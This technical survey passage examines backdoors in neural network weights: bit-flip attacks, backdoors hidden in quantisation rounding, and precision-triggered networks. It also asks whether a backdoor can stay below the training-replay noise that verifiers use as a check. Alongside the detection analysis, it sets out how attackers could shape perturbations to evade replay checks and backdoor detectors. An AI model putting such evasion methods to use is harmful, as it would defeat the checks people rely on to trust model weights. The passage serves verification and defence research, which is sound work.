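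The verifier could also quantise the rerun in the same way and compare the two 8-bit files, whose weights can differ only by whole steps. An l2 difference of 1,173 steps would correspond to about 1.4 million weights, or one in eight, each differing by one step. Ordinary training noise can produce this pattern, because a weight that differs by an eighth of a step between two runs has roughly a one-in-eight chance of rounding to a different value. Noise that small never moves a weight by 128 steps.

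The l2 measure is even less sensitive to a fixed number of flips in larger models. In a language model with 7 billion weights, the 84 flips would have the same l2 size as changing every weight by 0.014 of a step, though 84 flips might not be enough to put a backdoor in such a model.

All these comparisons require a reference value for each weight. To someone with only the altered file, ProFlip's weights would look as ordinary in size as those in Hong and colleagues' handcrafted backdoors.

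### Flips made after release

So far the altered weights have been in a file that the verifier can examine. If the attacker flips bits in memory after release, the file on disk does not change. The file's hash would be correct, a training rerun would match it within the tolerance, and a backdoor scan of the file would find nothing, because the backdoor exists only in the running copy.

An attacker can also tamper with training to prepare the model for a later bit flip, as in *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (2023). The earlier attacks assumed an honestly trained model. A verifier who repeats the declared training has some chance of noticing the tampering, as with Fu and colleagues' dormant backdoors, even though the final flip comes later.

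Detecting the flips themselves requires checking the weights while the model is running. Run-time integrity checks calculate a signature of the weights before deployment and compare it with new signatures taken from memory during use. In *Aegis*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that such checks can detect any change to the weights with almost no false alarms. But they object that the checks need a trusted monitoring program that runs continuously, which slows the system, and that some versions work only on particular hardware. They also object that detecting a change doesn't limit the harm. Memory with built-in error correction helps, but attackers have found ways around it.

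Bit flips can also target program code instead of the weights. *ObfusBFA* (2025) describes attacks in which one flipped bit in a shared software library can disrupt every neural network that uses it. Checking a signature of the weights would not detect this, because the weights do not change.

Wang and colleagues tried to make flips less useful instead of detecting them. Their defence, Aegis, attaches small extra classifiers to the network's hidden layers, so the network can classify an input before it reaches the final layer. For each input, Aegis randomly selects a few of these classifiers and uses the first answer that is confident enough. Changes to the final layer therefore cannot affect an input that is classified earlier. Wang and colleagues also trained the extra classifiers on outputs from a network with simulated flips, to make them less sensitive to changes in the layers before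 them. Aegis leaves the original weights unchanged, and clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in every test.

They then tested attackers who knew how Aegis worked and chose their flips to affect all the exits. The table gives the attack success rates on a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 50 flips.

| Attack | No defence | Aegis | Aegis, attack adapted to it |
|---|---|---|---|
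| TBT | 70.7% | 19.9% | 31.1% |
| ProFlip | 96.9% | 19.8% | 38.4% |
| TA-LBF | 100.0% | 6.3% | 60.8% |

The adapted attacks succeeded much less often than they did without a defence, but a 60.8% success rate is still far from safe. Much of the protection came from choosing exits at random. With fixed rules for leaving early, most inputs used the same few exits, and the adapted TA-LBF attack succeeded 99.1% of the time. More flips also helped the attacker. On another network, ordinary ProFlip succeeded 58.3% of the time against Aegis with 500 flips. Wang and colleagues present the defence as a way to make attacks harder, not to prevent them.

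A seemingly simpler defence is to restrict the values that weights can take, which limits how far a flip can move them. Networks with one-bit weights resist attacks that aim only to ruin accuracy, but they can be easier to backdoor. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, TBT needed only 50 flips on such a network to match the success it had with 206 on the ordinary version.

Aegis would probably help less against a diffuse perturbation. Its random exits work because bit flips cluster in one or a few layers, so many inputs can avoid their effects. But a diffuse perturbation changes the layers before every exit.

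### Backdoors that appear only after rounding

Garg and colleagues suggested that rounding could hide a backdoor. An attacker can also use rounding to create one. The full-precision model then treats triggered inputs normally, and the backdoor appears only when a user quantises the weights.

Rounding moves each weight by up to half a step. In a model without a backdoor, the directions of these moves are generally unrelated to the gradient for any trigger, so their effects on a triggered input mostly cancel. But an attacker who controls the full-precision weights can influence which way each one rounds. With a step of 0.01, for example, 0.0149 becomes 0.01 and 0.0151 becomes 0.02. If the attacker arranges the weights so that the rounding errors align with the gradient for triggered inputs, their effects add up, as they do in a diffuse perturbation. Each error is still at most half a step,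 as in ordinary rounding.

Coarser formats leave more room for a backdoor. In a layer whose largest weight is 0.5, rounding can shift a weight by up to half a step, which is about 0.002 with 8 bits and 0.036 with 4 bits. Garg and colleagues' attack on ResNet-20 mostly failed when each weight could change by at most 0.002, but worked when the limit was 0.005. The comparison is rough, because rounding allows only certain values, while Garg and colleagues could choose any value within their limit. It still suggests that 4-bit rounding is more than coarse enough to carry a backdoor in a similar network.

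Repeating the conversion exposes a backdoor passed off as rounding error, but it doesn't help here. Nobody tampered with the conversion, so the result will match the quantised file bit for bit. Testing the full-precision model won't reveal the backdoor either. The verifier has to compare the full-precision weights with those from a training rerun, which should reveal the attacker's adjustments if they exceed the tolerance.

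The weight changes needed for a rounding backdoor may be very small. In the example above, rounding enlarged a difference of 0.0002 between two weights fiftyfold, to 0.01. About one weight in ten, or 1.1 million in a network of 11 million, lies within a twentieth of a step of a rounding boundary, so a tiny adjustment is enough to change how it rounds. Training noise also pushes some weights across the boundary, but there is no reason to expect it to favour the directions that help a particular trigger. The attacker has to predict how the user will quantise the model, because a different step size moves the boundaries.

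### Networks that react to their numerical environment

The order and precision of a calculation can also serve as a trigger. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built image classifiers whose behaviour depends on the machine or software that runs them. They added "detector" neurons whose output depends on rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic the answer is 1. This difference can switch the rest of the network between normal and malicious behaviour. The switch affects every input, so this is not a backdoor in the usual sense.

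One of their handwritten-digit classifiers was 98.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic, and another did the opposite. Others were sensitive to the order of additions. On the same GPU with the same software, one network was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed one at a time. Such effects are hard to trigger reliably, and a second order-sensitive network showed the effect in only one of the eight environments they tried, and a third in none.

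Szász and colleagues then tested these networks with formal verification tools, which try to prove that no small change to an input can alter a network's answer. Every tool missed the precision-dependent behaviour and the hardest of the three order-dependent networks, but detected the easiest. The tools calculate limits on the network's output in exact arithmetic, and a real machine can produce a result outside those limits.

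An ordinary accuracy test can also miss this backdoor, because it covers only the environment in which the verifier runs it. Comparing weights should work much better, because the precision detector Szász and colleagues describe contains weights as large as 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, while the largest weight in Garg and colleagues' ResNet-20 was about 2.2. Rerunning the declared training would also not produce the added neurons. For a verifier who has only the finished network, Szász and colleagues consider deterministic environments the most promising, because a tool can follow the exact precision and order of operations that users' machines will use.

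## Are known backdoor perturbations smaller than honest training noise?

Whether a known backdoor perturbation is smaller than honest training noise depends on how much of the training the verifier repeats. Garg and colleagues' ResNet-20 backdoor was about 30 times smaller than the noise from repeating a whole training run, but about 30 times larger than the noise from repeating a single step. Both comparisons combine measurements from separate experiments, so they require converting the backdoor and the noise to a common scale first.

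### Noise after one step and after a whole run

Jia and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data (78,000 steps). They then repeated the training from the same starting weights with the same batches. The table divides each reproduction error by the reference distance, so 1 would mean the rerun ended as far from the original as an independently trained model.

| Distance measure | Whole run | Whole run, deterministic operations | One step |
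|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences (l1) | 0.974 | 0.582 | 0.001 |
| Euclidean distance (l2) | 0.955 | 0.569 | 0.001 |
| Largest single difference | 0.769 | 0.307 | 0.001 |
| 1 − cosine similarity | 0.914 | 0.46 | 0.0 |

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two lists of weights. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

The software library PyTorch offers deterministic replacements for some order-dependent operations. Using them reduced the l2 error by about 40%, but slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They did not reduce the error for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. Jia and colleagues think the main source of noise in that network lay outside the operations PyTorch can make deterministic.

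Jia and colleagues got a lower error on CIFAR-10 by repeating training one pass at a time than by repeating a whole run with deterministic operations. Shortening the segment this way didn't reduce speed or accuracy.

### Why the error grows with the segment

Jia and colleagues write a training step as

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η∇L(Wₜ) + zₜ

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and zₜ is the noise from hardware and software. They prove from this that the entropy of training, a logarithmic measure of how many paths it could take, grows in proportion to the number of steps. Entropy does not determine how far apart the paths end, however. For that, subtract the equations for two honest runs. While the runs are still close together, their difference d follows

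dₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηH)dₜ + (zₜ − z′ₜ)

where H is the Hessian of the loss and I leaves d unchanged. Each step therefore adds new noise and also rescales the old. In a direction where the loss curves upwards with ηh = 0.1, h being the curvature, a step removes a tenth of the existing difference. Where the loss curves downwards with ηh = −0.01, the difference grows by 1% per step, or almost fiftyfold over 390 steps if nothing else changes.

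The measurements suggest that amplification matters. If the noise from each step pointed in a random direction and later steps left it alone, the total would grow with the square root of the number of steps. Over the whole run, a one-step error of 0.001 would grow to 0.001 × √78,000, or about 0.28, and an error of 0.002 would grow to about 0.56. Jia and colleagues measured 0.955. The growth also has a ceiling, because two runs that have lost all trace of their common start are no farther apart than independent models.

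### The diffuse backdoor on the same scale

With a limit of 0.005 per weight, Garg and colleagues changed ResNet-20 by 4.20% of the l2 norm of its weights. To express that as a share of the reference distance, one needs to know how the reference distance compares with the norm. If two models have weights of the same norm R and cosine similarity c, the distance between them is

R√(2(1 − c))

If the weights are perpendicular, c is 0 and the distance is about 1.41R. The backdoor would then be 3.0% of the reference distance (4.20% / 1.41), 32 times smaller than the whole-run noise and 30 times larger than the one-step noise.

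The models were not quite perpendicular. In an appendix, Jia and colleagues give a reference distance of 71.43 in l2 and 0.83 in 1 − c, so the cosine similarity was 0.17. This may be because some weights tend towards similar values in every run, such as the scaling factors in normalisation layers, which usually start at 1. At this angle, the factor falls from 1.41 to 1.29, which implies a weight norm of about 55, and the backdoor rises to 3.3% of the reference distance.

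A second calculation doesn't use the angle. Changing each of 270,000 weights by at most 0.005 gives an l2 distance of at most 0.005 × √270,000, or 2.6, which is 3.6% of 71.43. This comparison assumes that the two groups' networks had weights of similar size, which Garg and colleagues' figures support. With a limit of 0.002 per weight, the l2 distance could be at most 1.04, and they report it as 1.76% of the norm. Their network's norm was therefore at most 59, close to the 55 implied for Jia and colleagues' network.

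Zhang and colleagues' distances for a different network give a similar share. The distance from their clean model to the same model with a backdoor added was 4.8% of the distance from the clean model to the backdoored model they trained from random weights.

The next table converts all the ResNet-20 attacks described earlier, using the measured angle.

| Limit per weight | Attack success rate | Backdoor as share of reference distance | Whole-run noise ÷ backdoor | Backdoor ÷ one-step noise |
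|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 18.11% | 1.4% | 70 | 14 |
| 0.005 | 90.62% | 3.3% | 29 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 99.78% | 5.3% | 18 | 53 |
| none | 99.98% | 7.1% | 13 | 71 |

Even the unrestricted attack's weight changes were far smaller than the noise of a whole training run. An attacker who only had to stay below that noise would not need to limit them, and could keep the better clean accuracy that came with looser limits.

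The last column is much less certain than the one before it because Jia and colleagues report the one-step error as 0.001 ± 0.001, rounded to three decimal places. If the true figure were 0.002, the ratio for the limit of 0.005 would fall from 33 to 16. If it were well below 0.001, the backdoor would stand out more than the table suggests.

Jia and colleagues tried to forge training records by reconstructing 50 training steps backwards from finished weights, then measured the error in reproducing those steps. The l2 error was 0.048 of the reference distance for ResNet-20 and 0.016 for ResNet-50. They considered both errors distinguishable from honest one-step noise, and the backdoor, at 0.033, falls between the two.

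### What a verifier would measure

Suppose the backdoor's direction is unrelated to that of the noise, so their sizes combine by Pythagoras's theorem. Comparing a full rerun with the clean weights gives an error of 0.955, and comparing it with the backdoored weights gives √(0.955² + 0.033²), or about 0.9556. Honest errors varied by about 0.004 in Jia and colleagues' experiment, seven times the amount the backdoor adds, so the verifier could not detect the backdoor from the l2 distance. Deterministic operations would hardly help, because the error would rise only from 0.569 to 0.570, again with a variation of 0.004.

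Repeating only the last step before release, by contrast, would give an error of about 0.001 for an honest file and 0.033 for the backdoored one. A tolerance of 0.01 would reject the backdoored file and still be about ten times the honest error.

Somewhere between these extremes, the noise becomes as large as the backdoor. If the noise from successive steps all pointed the same way, it would reach 0.033 after about 33 steps. If it pointed in random directions and was not amplified, it would take about 1,100 steps, the square of 33. With a one-step error of 0.002, the two figures would be 16 and 270. These estimates are rough, because strong amplification could make the noise reach that size sooner and damping could delay it. Still, developers commonly save checkpoints after each pass through CIFAR-10, and the 390 steps in one pass may already be too many for an l2 check to expose the backdoor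 clearly.

Rounding saved checkpoints has a much smaller effect. Jia and colleagues stored their checkpoints in a 16-bit format to halve the space and found that this added minimal error. For weights of this size, the rounding error would have an l2 norm of about 0.01, less than 1/200 of the backdoor's.

### Evidence from language models

Jia and colleagues published their measurements in 2021, using networks that are tiny by current standards. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) give more recent evidence on whole training runs in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took a language model with one billion weights and twice repeated its pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Both reruns used the original code and data order, and started from bit-for-bit the same weights as the original.

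Every model received the same safety training and was then tested on how often it complied with each of about 3,200 harmful requests phrased to get round that training. These rates were correlated between models, with a correction for the randomness of the answers. Two models built on the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.985, even though their safety training used the examples in different orders. For models from pretraining runs with different seeds, the correlation was 0.814. Repeating the pretraining with the same seed raised it only to 0.844, less than a fifth of the way to 0.985.

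The original developers had used different machines, but ordinary GPU noise was enough to produce nearly all the divergence. The two reruns shared hardware and software, and models built on them correlated at 0.851 with each other and at 0.839 and 0.842 with models from the original run. Chang and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of changing machines from zero. These correlations measure similarity between answers, not weights, but models whose weights had stayed close together would be unlikely to behave so differently.

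The 0.985 is encouraging for verifiers of fine-tuned models. If the verifier trusts the base model and repeats only the fine-tuning, the results will probably stay much closer together. The conversion above would not apply, because two models fine-tuned from one base are far from perpendicular. The reference distance between them would be a much smaller share of the weight norm, so a backdoor of 4.20% might be larger than the distance between two honest models.

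Choi and colleagues tested segments of intermediate length. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. They reran a segment honestly several times to find how large a tolerance it needed. When they trained a segment on an extra 5% of data from a different source, computer code, the error stood out from the honest ones. But they say that their protocol cannot detect attacks that change the weights by a small norm, and that such changes could insert backdoors. They do not measure how small the change would have to be. A segment of 1,000 steps is close to the upper end of the range estimated above for ResNet-20, although the noise in GPT-2 may grow at a different rate. No one appears to have published weight errors for a range of segment lengths in a large current language model.

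Noise also depends on how the trainer sets up the run. *CRIUgpu* (2025), a paper on saving and restoring running GPU programs, cites Megatron-LM, a framework for training large language models whose developers intend two runs of the same job in the same hardware and software environment to give identical checkpoints. Where this works, honest noise is zero, and a verifier who can use the same environment can detect a backdoor of any size. A dishonest trainer therefore has a reason to choose a noisier set-up, and a verifier should be wary of a tolerance based on the trainer's account of the noise.

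### Why equal size does not mean equal appearance

An edit of the same l2 size as the noise might still look quite different from it. Dividing the largest single difference by the typical one (the root mean square over all the weights) gives a simple measure of shape. In Jia and colleagues' figures for whole-run noise in ResNet-20, the largest difference was about 2.06 and the typical one 0.13, a ratio of 16. If the differences followed a single bell curve, the ratio for 270,000 weights would be about 5, so some weights must have varied far more than most. For Garg and colleagues' backdoor, the largest change was 0.005 and the typical one about 0.0045, a ratio of 1.1. Shrinking the whole-run noise to the same l2 size as the backdoor would still leave a largest difference of about 0.07, 14 times the backdoor's.

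Such even changes would be conspicuous in a plot of the differences, but a verifier who measured only the largest difference could miss them, even though that measurement easily exposes bit flips. In a one-step replay, the largest honest difference would be about 0.001 × 2.678, or 0.0027. The backdoor's largest difference is 0.005, only about twice that and well within the uncertainty of the measurement, while its l2 norm is 33 times that of the noise.

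Training noise probably varies between layers, because rounding errors tend to be larger where the numbers being added are larger, and gradients differ greatly in size between layers. Jia and colleagues do not break the noise down by layer, but their check on starting weights shows how quickly individual layers can change. They tested whether the weights in each layer still followed the distribution from which the developer claimed to have drawn them. On average, at least one layer of ResNet-20 failed after seven steps, when the network's accuracy was 10.5%, barely better than guessing. In ResNet-50, one step was enough. A planted change that is equally large in every layer could therefore be distinguishable from training noise even if its total size matched.

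Training noise is also correlated across weights. In a simple layer, training changes the weight from input j to neuron i by −η eᵢxⱼ, where η is the learning rate, xⱼ is the input and eᵢ measures how the neuron's total input affects the loss. A single rounding difference of r in eᵢ therefore shifts every weight entering that neuron by −ηrxⱼ, in proportion to its input. Adding an independent random number to each weight would reproduce the size of the noise but not this correlation.

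Over longer segments, the curvature of the loss also affects the noise. The equation for d shows that moderate upward curvature damps differences, while differences in flat directions persist. Zhang and colleagues' formula for a consistent backdoor also favours flat directions. Backdoors and noise may therefore overlap more than two random directions would, which would make a backdoor harder to separate from the noise. Measurements of total size cannot show how large this overlap is.

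The distance between two models' weights is also a poor guide to how differently they behave. If two hidden neurons swap places along with their connections, many weights change but every answer stays the same. Choi and colleagues point out that a layer with b hidden neurons has b! such arrangements, or about 21 trillion for 16 neurons. Some of the reference distance probably comes from such harmless differences. A small backdoor, by contrast, changes the model's answers to triggered inputs without moving the weights far.

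How easily an edit can be detected also depends on the stage of training. In Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, the learning rate fell tenfold towards the end, so the same gradient error would move the weights less in a late step than in an early one. The weights also travel less in late segments. If they move a distance of 10 in an early segment and 1 in the last, an edit of size 0.1 is 1% of the first distance and 10% of the second, so it is easier to see in Choi and colleagues' normalised error just before release. It is less clear how much the noise itself shrinks. When Jia and colleagues varied the learning rate over 12-step segments, the reproduction error changed little until the learning rate reached 1. A verifier would need to measure the noise in the final segment instead of taking a tolerance from earlier in the run.

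## Could a backdoor match the statistics of training noise as well as its size?

A backdoor could resemble training noise in three increasingly demanding ways. It could stay under a size limit, match a chosen list of summary statistics, or be indistinguishable from an honest training run by any test.

Published replay checks, such as the one Choi and colleagues describe, mostly apply a size limit, which reduces the noise to a single number. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* applies the same kind of limit to a language model's answers instead of its training. The 2026 paper treats tampering as floating-point noise, rather than a detectable attack, if its total error stays within the calibrated budget.

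A verifier could go beyond a size limit and compare summary statistics, such as the size of the difference in each layer, the ratio of the largest change to the typical one, or the correlation between weights that enter the same neuron. The unusually even changes in Garg and colleagues' ResNet-20 backdoor would be enough to make it stand out. But a fixed list of statistics is a weak obstacle in principle, because five statistics for each of 100 layers impose only 500 conditions on a network that may have 10 million weights. An enormous number of perturbations satisfy all 500, though experiments would have to show whether any of them is also a working backdoor. The verifier can make matching harder by keeping some of the statistics secret.

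Indistinguishability means that no possible test can reliably tell backdoored models from honest ones. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest gap any test could achieve between how often it flags backdoored models and how often it flags honest ones. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that this distance can be small for a restricted class of networks, but they compare freshly trained models with each other rather than a released file with a replay of its training.

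The verifier sees the backdoor and the training noise added together, so the backdoor's shape matters most when the two are similar in size. In a one-step replay of ResNet-20, the backdoor is large enough to detect whatever its shape, while in a full rerun the noise is so much larger that it determines nearly all the statistics. The two are similar in size for segments between these extremes.

### A Gaussian model of the noise

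Suppose the difference between the claimed weights and the weights from an honest replay follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on zero, with covariance S. S is a table with one row and one column for each weight. Its diagonal holds the variance of each weight's noise, and the other entries measure how much the noise in each pair of weights varies together.

As before, g is the gradient of the target label's score on a triggered input. To first order, training noise d shifts that score by gᵀd, the sum of each weight's noise times its gradient entry. The shift also follows a bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation √(gᵀSg).

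For example, suppose two weights have gradient entries of 3 and 4, and each has noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. If their noise is independent, the variance of the score is 3² × 0.02² + 4² × 0.02² = 0.01, so its standard deviation is 0.1. If the two weights always move by equal amounts in the same direction, the standard deviation is (3 + 4) × 0.02 = 0.14. If they always move by equal amounts in opposite directions, it is (4 − 3) × 0.02 = 0.02. S therefore has to include the correlations as well as the size of each weight's noise.

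Let m be the shift that the backdoor must produce. If the correct class leads the target label by just under 8 on a triggered input, for instance, m is 8. Then define

z = m / √(gᵀSg)

This is the required shift, counted in standard deviations of the honest shift. It is also the smallest size the backdoor can have relative to the noise. When the noise in different weights is independent, one can measure that size by dividing each weight's change by the standard deviation of its noise and taking the l2 norm of the results. The general formula for this standardised size is √(δᵀS⁻¹δ), where δ is the weight perturbation and S⁻¹ is the inverse of S. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result in algebra, gives

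(gᵀδ)² ≤ (gᵀSg)(δᵀS⁻¹δ)

A working backdoor needs gᵀδ to equal m, so its standardised size is at least z, whichever weights it changes. If training noise follows a bell curve, the probability density at a perturbation of standardised size s is e^(−s²/2) times the density at zero. However an attacker rearranges the perturbation, its density is therefore at most e^(−z²/2) times the density at zero.

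If a backdoor shifts the score by m = 8 and the standard deviation across honest replays is 0.1, z is 80. On a bell curve, honest noise has a chance of about 1 in 10¹³⁹² of shifting the score that far. If the standard deviation were 4, z would be 2, and about one honest replay in 44 would shift the score as far as the backdoor does. So honest noise can believably explain a backdoor only if honest replays sometimes contain the same backdoor.

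### Detecting the shift without knowing the trigger

A verifier who knew g could calculate the shift in the score and see that it was 80 standard deviations from zero. But g depends on the trigger and the target label, and anyone who knew those could test for the backdoor by running the model on a triggered input.

Without g, the verifier can still measure the total standardised squared size of the difference. For honest noise in 10 million weights, this is in effect a sum of 10 million squared standard normal variables, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the total averages 10 million with a standard deviation of √20,000,000, or about 4,470. A backdoor with the smallest possible standardised size, 80, raises the average total by 80² = 6,400, which is only 1.4 standard deviations.

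If the verifier sets the threshold so that 1% of honest files fail, this test catches the backdoor about 19% of the time. On average, the backdoor moves each weight by only a fortieth of the standard deviation of that weight's noise, which makes little difference to a total that ignores the direction of the movements.

The test weakens as the network grows. The table uses z = 80 for every network, but a real network's z would depend on its gradient and noise.

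| Number of weights | Standard deviation of the honest total | Rise caused by the backdoor, in standard deviations | Detection rate with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270,000 | 735 | 8.7 | over 99.9% |
| 10 million | 4,470 | 1.4 | 19% |
| 7 billion | 118,000 | 0.05 | 1.2% |

A verifier who doesn't fully know g can guess a trigger and target label, compute the gradient they imply, and calculate how far the observed difference shifts the corresponding score. If the guessed gradient has a similarity of c to the true one, where 1 means the same direction after allowing for the noise, the shift is about 80c standard deviations. A random direction in 10 million dimensions has a similarity of about 0.0003, so the shift is about 0.025 standard deviations, which is too small to tell the verifier anything.

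A similarity of 0.1, however, gives a score of 8. A verifier who tried a million candidates would need a threshold of about 5.6 to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, and a candidate with a similarity of 0.07 would reach it. An approximate guess at the trigger might therefore expose the backdoor in the weights even if the guess failed to activate it. The difficulty is finding such a guess. A short list of single words may be enough for some language-model backdoors, but no comparable list exists for all possible image patterns or long phrases.

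A verifier could also look for a general property of backdoored models. *CLIBE* (2024), a detector for language-model backdoors with variable triggers, tests how a finished model responds to further small changes in its weights. In a simplified two-class setting with Gaussian data, the paper proves that some small weight change makes a backdoored model give the target label with high confidence, while no small change does so in a benign model. The theorem assumes that both models perform well, and it doesn't show that a backdoor constrained to resemble training noise would respond the same way. But it does show that a verifier could use information that the size and shape of the weight difference leave out.

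### Where the model breaks down

Real training noise may not follow a bell curve. The test that uses g would still work, because Chebyshev's inequality limits how often extreme values occur in any distribution with a finite variance. At most one honest replay in 6,400 could shift the score by 80 standard deviations or more.

The total-size test is more fragile. If some replays are slightly noisier than others throughout the network, the total varies much more than the Gaussian model predicts. In Jia and colleagues' whole-run experiment with ResNet-20, the l2 error varied by about 0.4%, roughly three times the variation expected from 270,000 independent, equally noisy weights. In a network of 10 million weights, a 0.4% variation in length would change the squared total by about 80,000, more than ten times the 6,400 added by the backdoor. A perturbation would then have to be about 15% as long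 as the noise to raise the total length by three standard deviations.

Sometimes the noise can take only a few values. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied language models whose publishers had rounded the weights to a coarser format, and found that compiling the rounding software differently changed some of the stored weights. Repeating the conversion with the same program on the same machine gave identical files, but four honest rebuilds of one model in different environments gave three distinct results. A verifier who models such noise as a bell curve could accept changes that no honest rebuild would produce. If the list of possible environments is short, the verifier can instead reproduce each result and accept only exact matches.

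Neural networks are also nonlinear, so the first-order approximation behind z can be inaccurate. If the score curves upwards as the weights move, a smaller perturbation than the bound suggests may be enough, and if it curves downwards, the attacker needs a larger one. The approximation should work best for short segments, where honest replays stay close together and one gradient describes them all reasonably well. After a whole run, the replays may have reached different solutions, and the gradient at one may not describe the others well. A researcher who knows the trigger can avoid the approximation by running triggered inputs through many honest replays and measuring the spread of the scores.

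S is also hard to estimate. For 10 million weights, it has about 50 trillion distinct entries. Ten honest replays give information about at most ten of the 10 million directions, so the estimated matrix has no inverse and the verifier cannot calculate the standardised size without a simplifying assumption. For example, the verifier could assume that the noise in a layer's weights is independent, with equal variance. An attacker could then exploit any real correlations that this assumption omits. But the attacker has the same shortage of data and cannot be sure of matching correlations that nobody has measured.

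The spread of a single score is much easier to estimate. Ten replays give its standard deviation to within roughly 25%, so the estimate of a true z of 80 would typically fall between about 65 and 105. Having few honest runs is therefore a serious obstacle only for a verifier who doesn't know which score to check.

The need to preserve clean accuracy works in the verifier's favour. Honest noise shifts clean and triggered scores together to some extent, because their gradients overlap. Suppose that the clean scores predict a share R² of the honest variation in the triggered score. If the backdoor must leave the clean scores unchanged, it can use only the remaining variation, and the smallest standardised size becomes

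z = m / √(gᵀSg × (1 − R²))

With R² = 0.75, the usable standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and z doubles to 160. The squared total then rises by 25,600. Even in a network of 10 million weights, that is 5.7 standard deviations, which an ideal total-size test would almost always catch.

A backdoor that must work on many triggered images faces a similar penalty, because a single perturbation has to shift all their scores. If ordinary training noise moves those scores with a correlation of 0.25, shifting a large set of them by 8 each also raises the squared total by at least about 25,600. Neither correlation appears to have a published value for training noise. The attacker could accept small changes in the clean scores as long as the answers stayed the same, so the true penalty would be smaller than the formula implies.

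Garg and colleagues limited how much each weight could change, which often lowered clean accuracy. In a word-LSTM, a text classifier that reads a sentence word by word, accuracy on film reviews fell from 80.78% to 76.32% with a limit of 0.005, but only to 80.36% with no limit. Requiring the changes to match the correlations in training noise would be a different constraint, and its effect on accuracy is unknown.

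### What experiments have tested

No published experiment appears to have optimised a backdoor against a measured distribution of training noise. Garg and colleagues limited only how much each weight could change. Other researchers have hidden backdoors within the variation seen without tampering, masked them with random noise, or compared tampering with measured numerical differences, but they have not done all three on the same model using noise from repeated training.

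The idea of keeping malicious weights within the spread of honest ones goes back at least to *A Little Is Enough* by Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), who studied distributed learning. In this setup, many computers, called workers, train copies of a model on different portions of the data and send their weights to a central server, which tries to exclude malicious workers by discarding unusual weights. Baruch and colleagues kept each malicious weight within a range estimated from the workers' own results, and put backdoors into classifiers of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images without reducing their accuracy. They report that the attack overcame all the existing defences, including one that examined each weight separately and one based on Euclidean distance.

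The spread among honest workers in that experiment came mainly from their different data, though. A replay uses the same data in the same order, so its spread should be much narrower, leaving less room for the backdoor. Keeping each weight within its usual range also doesn't reproduce the relationships between weights. In the 10-million-weight example, shifting every weight by one standard deviation would look ordinary for each weight but would add 10 million to the sum of squares, more than 2,000 times that sum's usual standard deviation.

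Baruch and colleagues also found that malicious weights could be closer to the average than those of honest workers. The network has so many weights that every honest worker has at least a few far from the average. An honest replay adds its own noise, so a verifier should also treat an unusually small difference as suspicious.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, come closer to the statistical question. They masked a sparse backdoor with random Gaussian noise and compared the result with reference models that contained only the noise. They ran three existing detectors on ten models of each kind for each of nine combinations of network and image dataset. They then measured each detector's advantage, the absolute difference between the shares of backdoored and reference models it flagged. An advantage of 1 would mean perfect detection.

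The average was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, or 0.12 overall. Even these low figures may overstate the detectors' success, because the measure ignores the sign of each difference and chance differences therefore cannot cancel out. A detector that flagged 30% of models at random would average about 0.16 when tested on ten backdoored and ten clean models. FeatureRE's lower figure is no better evidence of the detector's skill or the backdoors' stealth, since in most cases it flagged either every model or none.

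The backdoors themselves worked unevenly, as a selection of the results shows.

| Network and images | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |

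A user who knew the original accuracy would notice the losses in ResNet-18 but not the loss in the vision transformer. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), which uses a related approach, reports minimal loss of clean accuracy and a high attack success rate under every defence it tested. Part of that success came from the input trigger, which also fooled the clean model, though less reliably.

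Neither result shows that a backdoor can pass a training replay. Choudhary and colleagues' detectors had no replay to compare with, and their added noise did not come from training. They calibrated the noise to the spread of the original weights and added it only to the finished model's fully connected layers. A verifier who replayed the last step would see both the noise and the backdoor, and could notice that the excess was confined to a few layers.

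*TensorCommitments* (2026), a method for checking language-model answers, has the opposite limitation. Some of its tests scale the tampering to the measured variation within a layer, so the changes have a natural size, but they are random noise rather than an optimised backdoor. *Trusting What You Cannot See* and *TAO* (2025) examine tampering within a numerical tolerance, but neither tests a trigger backdoor shaped to match training noise.

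Liu and Tsai compared tampering to honest differences they had measured, though those differences came from converting weights to a coarser format. Their main security tests used a language model with 1.5 billion weights. When they changed weights at uniformly random positions by the smallest possible step, their statistics could miss changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights, or about 3 million. They calibrated this figure on five pairs of honest builds, and it grows as the verifier allows more environments. Adding a measure of the largest change helped detect a few large edits. But the statistics missed a targeted edit to the model's embedding, the table that converts words into lists of numbers. Liu and Tsai recommend exact reproduction instead.

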